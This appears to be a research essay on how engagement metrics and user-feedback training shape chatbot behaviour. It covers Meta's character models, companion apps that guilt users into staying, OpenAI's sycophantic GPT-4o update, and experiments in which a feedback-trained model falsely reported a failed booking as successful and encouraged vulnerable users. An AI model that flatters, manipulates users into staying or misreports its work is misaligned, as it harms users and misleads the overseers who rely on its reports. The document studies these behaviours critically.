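Breadth measures how regularly people used the product, and depth measures how much they used it. An appendix suggests that depth was counted in messages sent. Depth excludes anyone who didn't use the product during the test, so it can rise even if nobody chats more. If five people send 20 messages each and another five send 2 each, the average is 11. If the second five stop using the product entirely, the average rises to 20.

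The table gives each post-launch version's lift over the model it was tested against. It also gives reward-model win rates, which measure how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. "Internal" means conversations with staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
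| V9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but by their own figures only six did, since V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had statistically significant gains on both measures. If every gain lasted and each version was tested against the one before it, breadth still rose by about 21% and depth by about 74% in eight months. However, each test lasted only a week, and some of the gain may have been due to novelty.

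Some of the gains came from pictures rather than from how the characters talked. V9 introduced pictures on request, and in a separate test that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, almost exactly V9's total gain. In V10 the characters began sending pictures unprompted, which the team calls the main reason for that version's gain.

### V12 and the 65% ceiling

Judging by the reward model trained on user traffic, which preferred its replies 70.7% of the time, V12 looked like the best version yet. But engagement depth fell by 2.9%, a barely statistically significant drop, and breadth didn't change. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They adopted a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and report that V13 to V15 stayed within it.

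V14 exceeded the 65% ceiling, with a win rate of 68.1%, and had the largest breadth gain. V11, which predates the rule, was also above 65% and had the second-largest gain. Breadth gains rise unevenly with win rate up to 68.1%, then vanish at 70.7%. This resembles an overoptimisation curve, but only one version is on the falling side, and the versions also differed in other ways. Elsewhere in the paper, the team mentions a limit of 70%, which fits the figures better. A strict 65% ceiling would have blocked the two versions with the largest breadth gains.

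The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version after launch. The team recommends monitoring this gap as well, but one failure is very little evidence for deciding how large a gap should trigger a warning.

### Why users' reactions made poor rewards

The user-signal models mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues decided for several reasons not to use the user-signal models as rewards in reinforcement learning, although they were a natural choice because their signals came from real users rather than paid annotators.

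People tend to give a thumbs up only to the final answer. For example, a user might ask a character to plan a birthday party, and the character might ask how old the child is. The user answers, gets a plan and gives it a thumbs up. The question gets no rating, even though the plan depended on it, so a model trained on these ratings learns to skip the question and write something long. A reward for continued conversation could instead teach the model to ask too many questions, because any question invites a reply.

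People also press thumbs up as they leave, when the chatbot is saying "thank you" and "have a good night". The signal model then scores pleasantries highly, a problem the team likened to ChatGPT's trouble with sycophancy. Mood also carries over, so a user who was delighted three messages ago may like whatever comes next. Some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others, so a model can predict a thumbs up by detecting romantic role-play, for example, without assessing the reply's quality.

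This is why Meta used these signals only for rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports better results from using "love" reactions as a primary reward. Across ten past model updates, the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate, and the reactions were also associated with long-term retention. But the paper warns against using this reward alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

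### How the characters changed

Meta's characters became more cheerful and less preachy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8, and the share without a moralising tone rose from 76% in V4 to 95% in V11. The rate of needless refusals on internal prompts fell from 20% to 15% over the project. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 27% in V2 to 6% in V8, so training for engagement didn't prevent gains on other measures.

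V7 did lose some skill. It scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on basic programming problems, compared with 86.0%. Later versions regained some of the maths skill but not the programming skill.

Emoji use was hard to control, even without a direct reward for it. In one experiment, the engineers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The engineers concluded that the chatbot was copying and exaggerating the style of the conversation so far.

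Nie and colleagues argue that the process corrects itself as long as the team monitors it, so that when one version gets worse in some respect, the next few repair the damage. Their best evidence is the refusal rate, which jumped to 29% in V5 and was back to 17% by V10. They also say that emoji use surged in V11 and V12 and that the team then brought it down. But in the full results, emoji appear in 16% and 17% of those versions' replies, less than in V10, and there are no figures for later versions. Perhaps the text is based on a different set of prompts. The programming score directly contradicts the claim that the process corrects itself, because it fell from 70.0% in V8 to 55.8% in V14 with only a brief recovery.

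Calling the process "self-correcting" also credits it with the work of the engineers, who saw a metric get worse and changed the training data or the annotators' guidelines. They could only do that for things they measured. The sentiment figures stop at V8, before the largest gains in engagement, so outsiders can't tell whether V11 or V14 increased engagement by being even more cheerful. And although the paper lists well-being among the purposes of the product, it reports no measure of loneliness, dependence, regret or flattery. A 19% rise in depth might mean that people enjoyed their conversations more, or that some of them chatted for longer than they meant to.

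Research on people who came to harm suggests why such measures matter. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to express romantic interest. In either case, a reward model trained to predict whether a conversation will continue would tend to score such messages highly.

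### Replies to goodbyes

A user's wishes and an engagement metric conflict most plainly when the user tries to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded when someone said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, including guilt ("You're leaving already?"), neediness, and role-played physical restraint.

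| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no paid extras at the time and shows that a companion can simply let people leave. But a declared aim of engagement doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Chai, which had published a method for increasing engagement, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The researchers say they don't know whether the behaviour came from training, the developers' instructions to the model or something else.

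Chatbot replies designed to delay a user's departure do prolong conversations. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the teaser "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics fell in between. In a second experiment, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

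Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, while the pushier replies provoked short, irritated answers. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Among the people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, but others weren't, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" to a chatbot that had begged them to stay.

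De Freitas and colleagues then showed 1,137 other people the same replies and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved this way. The average was 74 for physical restraint and 46 for a neutral goodbye. The teaser averaged 43, about the same as the neutral goodbye, although people rated it as more manipulative. Participants were judging an imaginary app, but if real users act the same way, a company that selects on retention as well as time spent would tend to remove the begging and keep the teaser.

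### Closing questions and teasers

General-purpose assistants have a milder version of this habit. In May 2025 Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom complained that AI companies were trying to "juice engagement". Whenever he asked a chatbot something, he said, "at the end it asks another little question" (Slashdot, *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*). NDTV reported that Systrom thought this was a deliberate way to inflate time spent and daily active users. OpenAI replied that its model often lacks the information it needs for a good answer and may ask for more.

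That is a fair defence of asking how old the child is before planning the party, but it doesn't cover Systrom's complaint, which was about questions added to answers that are already complete. Still, the habit alone doesn't prove he is right about the motive. Annotators may like offers of further help, and a model trained on their choices would learn to make such offers even if nobody was trying to increase usage.

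OpenAI has since tried to reduce the more blatant form. On 3 March 2026 it released a new default model for ChatGPT, promising smoother conversations with fewer "unnecessary dead ends" in its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). Later that month it updated the model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026). OpenAI's examples included "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". Removing dead ends could well have produced the teasers, since a teaser invites another reply, but OpenAI hasn't said where they came from.

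Researchers disagree about how far an assistant should encourage further conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of social behaviour in chatbots, counts prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for as a violation. *EthicMind* (2026) gives higher marks to replies that encourage further dialogue or reflection, although it exempts goodbyes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked people in vulnerable conversations fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. It treats this as a problem, arguing that such questions help people work through a difficulty instead of brooding on it.

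These positions are easier to reconcile if we look at whether the chatbot's closing line withholds part of the answer. For the student with the history essay, "There's one mistake that could sink your grade. Want to know what it is?" is a hook, because the mistake belonged in the answer. "Do you want to try rewriting the second paragraph yourself?" offers the student something the answer couldn't contain. Both lines keep the conversation going equally long, so a company can't tell them apart by conversation length. It could learn more by removing closing lines for a random group of users and checking whether they still got what they came for. If they did, and in fewer messages, the lines were mostly hooks.

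## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o updates of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily. Unlike Chai and Meta, which had set out to make their chatbots engaging, OpenAI was improving a general-purpose assistant, but it rewarded the model partly for pleasing users.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. OpenAI published a postmortem on 2 May 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries published an investigation in The New York Times that November. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on how clearly staff had warned of the problem.

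### What changed in training

In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them into a single model. The April 2025 update combined better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

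One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the "primary reward signal" that had been limiting sycophancy. The postmortem doesn't describe that signal or say how the rewards were weighted. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

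Testing changes one at a time can easily miss a problem like this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing reward puts an honest reply 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. With any one change the honest reply still leads by 1.8 points, and with any two it leads by 0.6. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.6 and training begins to reinforce flattery. An engineer who tested each change alone would see the honest reply win every time, and would have to measure the size of its lead to notice that each change cut it by 40%.

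Adding a new reward signal can also weaken the influence of an existing one whose weight stays the same. For example, if the primary reward has half the total weight and engineers add a signal with a quarter as much weight as the existing total, the primary reward's share falls to 40%.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published just before the postmortem, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI trains its models, while the postmortem says the April update introduced them as an extra reward. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to select responses for fine-tuning, as Meta did, but neither explains the difference.

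Training may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" during a conversation. Such an instruction could encourage flattery without any change to the model's weights. Pliny identified it by comparing the prompt with the one used after the rollback. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency measure, so the comparison is better evidence of how OpenAI tried to fix the problem than of what caused it.

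### How OpenAI chose HH

Each version of the update used a slightly different method to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. Of the handful that reached A/B tests, one that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In its postmortem, OpenAI confirms only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. It lists "usage patterns" among the things it examines in A/B tests, but gives no results.

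Training must have made HH flattering before the A/B test, because picking one of a handful of finalists carries too little information to teach a model to flatter. HH may have won the test because of its flattery or because it was better at something else. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing how the other finalists behaved and scored.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge what it is like to use. According to one member, the team said HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

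OpenAI gives a milder account. It acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but made its formal objection about tone. The difference matters because, if the employees are right, colleagues had already named the danger that OpenAI says its review process failed to identify.

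OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and positive feedback from users against its testers' unease. It says it released the update because of the user feedback, and that this was the wrong call.

Even a well-run A/B test could easily have missed rare harm. OpenAI later found that 0.07% of users in a sample showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 7 people in a test group of 10,000. If a new model raised that rate by half, the group would contain three or four more cases, well within the range of chance. To detect such a rise four times out of five, OpenAI would need roughly 110,000 people in each group and a way to identify the cases. In spring 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations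 and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

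Several things may explain why people in the A/B test liked a model that others mocked a few days later. OpenAI said, in part, that short-term feedback doesn't capture how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first and then tire of them. Publicity probably mattered too. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT has called brilliant doesn't know that it praises everyone's plan, but people who compare answers online find out quickly. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose tastes may have differed from those of the average person in the test.

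OpenAI withdrew HH, its most flattering model, and went back to GG, an update from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to lose the gains GG had brought in maths, science and coding, so it still gave the model to hundreds of millions of people a day.

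Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT knew them better than any human and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

### Millions of comparisons a day

The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* traces GPT-4o's appeal to earlier training on user approval, citing unnamed people involved in that training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses and asked them to choose one. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the finished model was popular with users. Engineers kept relying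 on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

If this account is right, the April update added thumbs data to a model already trained on another kind of approval. That would help explain why GG was sycophantic too, since undoing the April changes would leave the earlier training in place. The amount of data also matters, because millions of comparisons a day carry enough information to teach a detailed conversational style, while a single choice among final candidates does not.

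The poor results in science and reasoning suggest that training on the signals affected how the model answered more than what it knew. They don't show that all of GPT-4o's appeal was flattery, because people may also have preferred clearer or more practical answers, and a science test could easily miss those improvements. OpenAI's postmortem doesn't mention LUPO, so the link between it and the sycophancy of GG and HH is an inference from the journalists' accounts.

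### Harm and the lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and it told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

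HH can't account for most of this. It was the default for only a few days, and Raine's conversations about suicide began the month before its release. The cases also don't show how much GPT-4o's manner contributed, because some people among hundreds of millions of users would have had crises anyway. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month as they used ChatGPT. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because heavy use does harm or because people who are already lonely or distressed use ChatGPT more.

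Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI argued in court that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Seven more suits followed that November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Those allegations concern the model's original launch in 2024.

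California's courts have since brought such cases together in San Francisco. The shared issue is whether GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that OpenAI faced about two dozen suits by July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. The number of coordinated suits had reached 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A federal judge refused in April to pause a separate wrongful-death case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

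Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. Florida had sued in June. Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

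All of these remain allegations. On 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. A verdict against the company wouldn't necessarily establish why the model behaved as it did. For example, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that four of the early cases accuse OpenAI of violating California's law against aiding and encouraging suicide, and a jury could decide this from the conversations alone. Internal documents such as HH's A/B results and reward weights would be more useful for understanding the training, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to obtain them.

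### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

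OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, which set off what Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the largest user backlash in the company's history. Some people said GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Altman admitted that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout", but said only a very small percentage of users had formed such relationships with a model.

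By mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, saying OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. Customers could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees who had access to it, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the memo with the 5% goal for daily active users.

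OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times reported that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number at least 200,000.

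GPT-4o's share of users was also higher than 0.1% among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twelve pays, as in late 2026, then 0.1% of all users is about 1.2% of paying users. Some of this small but determined minority used the version of GPT-4o still available to developers to train replacements on their own computers.

### Why demand outlasted the fix

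OpenAI withdrew a flattering model in April and restored one in August, both times under public pressure. The two sets of complaints probably came from largely different people. Those who ridiculed the cereal cafe answer wanted less validation, while many of those who missed GPT-4o wanted its warmth back. No single default could satisfy both groups, which is a fair reason to offer a choice of personalities.

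A company can change how much weight a training run gives to user approval, but people's tastes stay much the same and still influence the model in other ways. They affect which responses people choose, which candidate does best in an A/B test, who cancels a subscription and who protests. One of OpenAI's first promises after the rollback was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with compliments that soon become tiresome, but it would do little about validation that people value for months, since GPT-4o's most devoted users were satisfied for a long time.

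Repeated selection could also undo a fix gradually. In the earlier example with ten candidates, compliments rose by about 0.46 standard deviations per round. At that rate, four or five releases would undo a fix that lowered flattery by two standard deviations, and GPT-4o had about that many in its first year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rate. A fixed limit on flattery would last longer, and OpenAI promised something close to one when it said it would block launches over behaviour problems even if A/B results looked good.

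Meeting users' demand for warmth doesn't have to make a model more flattering. A friendly chatbot can still correct a student who thinks Napoleon caused the French Revolution. OpenAI says it took account of people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can adjust how warm and enthusiastic these newer models are. To find out whether OpenAI has separated warmth from flattery, someone would have to test whether the model corrects mistakes as often on its warmest setting as on its coolest. If it corrects fewer on the warmest setting, the users most drawn to validation can get more of it by choosing that setting.

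### A wrong weight, a missing test or a growth incentive

A badly weighted reward can help explain why HH flattered people, a missing test why OpenAI didn't stop it, and a growth incentive why the company trusted its metrics over its testers.

The badly weighted reward is the explanation with the most direct evidence. OpenAI's engineers could examine how they had trained HH, and both the postmortem and the Times investigation attribute the problem largely to the weight given to responses that users liked. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, a week after the release, and reported no experiment in which it retrained HH without the thumbs data. Such an experiment would best isolate the effect, and other researchers have since run similar ones on other models. The weight used in April also can't explain why GG was sycophantic a month earlier.

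OpenAI admits that it had no sycophancy test for releases. It could have built one, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A bad score would have given HH's critics quantitative evidence to weigh against the A/B results, and might have changed the decision. Even with a test, OpenAI would still have had to decide how much to give up to reduce sycophancy. It later went back to GG, despite Altman's criticism of it, because it wanted to keep the gains in maths, science and coding.

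The evidence that a growth incentive drove OpenAI's decision is weaker for April than for October. By April the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and according to the four employees HH did well on it. But in its account of the decision, OpenAI mentions only that users liked the model. A company with no interest in growth could make the same mistake by assuming that whatever users like is useful to them. The quick rollback doesn't show whether growth was the motive, because a company seeking growth would also have reason to withdraw a model that was being ridiculed.

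The evidence from October is much more direct. In one message, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that competition was intense, and linked to a target for daily users. In his "code red" memo in December, Altman again referred to user signals. Both documents were written after OpenAI had diagnosed the problem with user feedback and promised to test for sycophancy, though they can't explain a decision made in April.

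## Experiments on what causes flattery and manipulation

The usual explanation for chatbots' flattery is that people reward it, and training on those rewards makes models flatter or manipulate people more. Even if both claims are true, today's chatbots may have come to flatter for other reasons. OpenAI's trouble with flattery in GPT-4o fits the usual explanation but doesn't show that it is right, because the company changed several things at once.

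Ethan Perez and others showed in 2022 that chatbots echo the views a user states. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and others found the same behaviour in commercial assistants, and found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written flattering answer. Many researchers have since named preference training as the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that few of them checked whether the model already flattered users before that training.

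### Do people reward flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said they were. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. This second comparison excludes replies that took no explicit side, which made up about 70% of the typical model's replies.

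The team asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns, to test whether people like being sided with. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and the rest got one that didn't. Those with the flattering chatbot rated its replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They trusted it more, and rated themselves 0.6 points (13%) more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also a full point more certain that they had been right in the conflict, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

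How much this shows about flattery depends on how the other chatbot behaved. In the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that they instructed the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither instruction depended on who was right. Participants, some of whom had presumably been in the right, may therefore have been marking down a chatbot that condemned them whatever they said, rather than rewarding flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

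In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the flattering reply contradicted the human consensus. They still rated it higher than the reply that didn't flatter them, by 0.6 of a point in one experiment and 0.9 in the other. Rewriting the replies in a warm, chatty style did not significantly change how people rated their quality or how far the replies swayed them. People rewarded the verdict, which is encouraging for a company that wants to keep a model's warmth and drop its flattery.

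Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched Reddit's ChatGPT forum for posts about flattery from the second half of 2025. Many people found the constant praise irritating, and some tested for it by proposing a deliberately bad business idea or putting the same question to another chatbot. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and valued it. The posts don't show how common either reaction is, because a keyword search for complaints about flattery will mostly find people who have noticed it.

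The complaints are compatible with the experiments if people mark down the flattery they notice. In the live chats, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants did the critical one. If that is typical, training on ratings would tend to remove obvious flattery, such as "What a brilliant question!", and keep subtler flattery, such as taking the user's side in an argument with their sister.

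### Ratings from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people rate real conversations with Claude. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, used Claude itself to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, at 0.076%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. When Claude put a user's beliefs at risk, it usually did so through flattery, by giving users the confirmation they were looking for.

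To measure approval, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. When the text showed that harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had acted or judged against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it, gave far fewer thumbs up than average. People who had adopted a false belief still gave more than average, presumably because they still believed it and so had not noticed any harm when they gave the rating.

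This evidence comes from real users, but it is observational. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply, and someone in distress may give a high rating simply because they are grateful to have been heard. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so researchers can't tell which reply led to it.

User ratings affect a model only through what the company builds from them. Sharma and colleagues tested one such product, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large batches. The share of disempowering replies among its picks stayed about the same as the batches grew. This reward model therefore didn't reproduce the bias towards such replies in users' raw ratings, but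 it didn't make them less common either. Whether a company trains directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or uses a reward model like this one could therefore matter a great deal.

### Training on ratings that a model can exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model directly on thumbs up and down from simulated users. Other language models played the users because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They trained it to make replies that got a thumbs up more likely and replies that got a thumbs down less likely, then gathered new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

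The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In the first, users tempted by drugs or violence wanted encouragement, and within a few rounds of training the model gave it. In the second, the model learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip by bringing up the weather in New York.

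At first, every simulated user was open to this kind of exploitation. The team then made most users in the encouragement setting sensible and left only 2% who would reward harmful replies. The model learned to identify that 2% from their self-descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

So few users can have such an effect because training adjusts the model conversation by conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest advice earns a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of exploitable ones, while encouraging a bad habit earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are exploitable, honest advice for everyone gets 79% approval overall, and encouragement for everyone gets about 12%. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets 80.2% by being honest with ordinary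 users and encouraging exploitable ones. A manager watching average approval would hardly notice that gain of 1.2 points, but in conversations with exploitable users, encouragement gets 60 points more approval than honest advice.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues made standard safety examples up to three quarters of the training data, but the harmful behaviour barely declined. They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, screening stopped the trained model from lying about the ticket, but the model then relied more on talking people out of the trip, which is harder to catch.

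Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change in the model's behaviour. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged the vulnerable users. A test that uses ordinary questions from ordinary users won't reveal behaviour that appears only with a few users.

These users rewarded harm because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do the same. It does show that training will produce a model that finds and exploits such users if they exist. The team admits that the smoking scenario is unrealistic but argues that even a tiny minority of such users would be enough for this to happen, which the result for 2% supports. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, published the same year, in which training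 on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

### Competing for an audience

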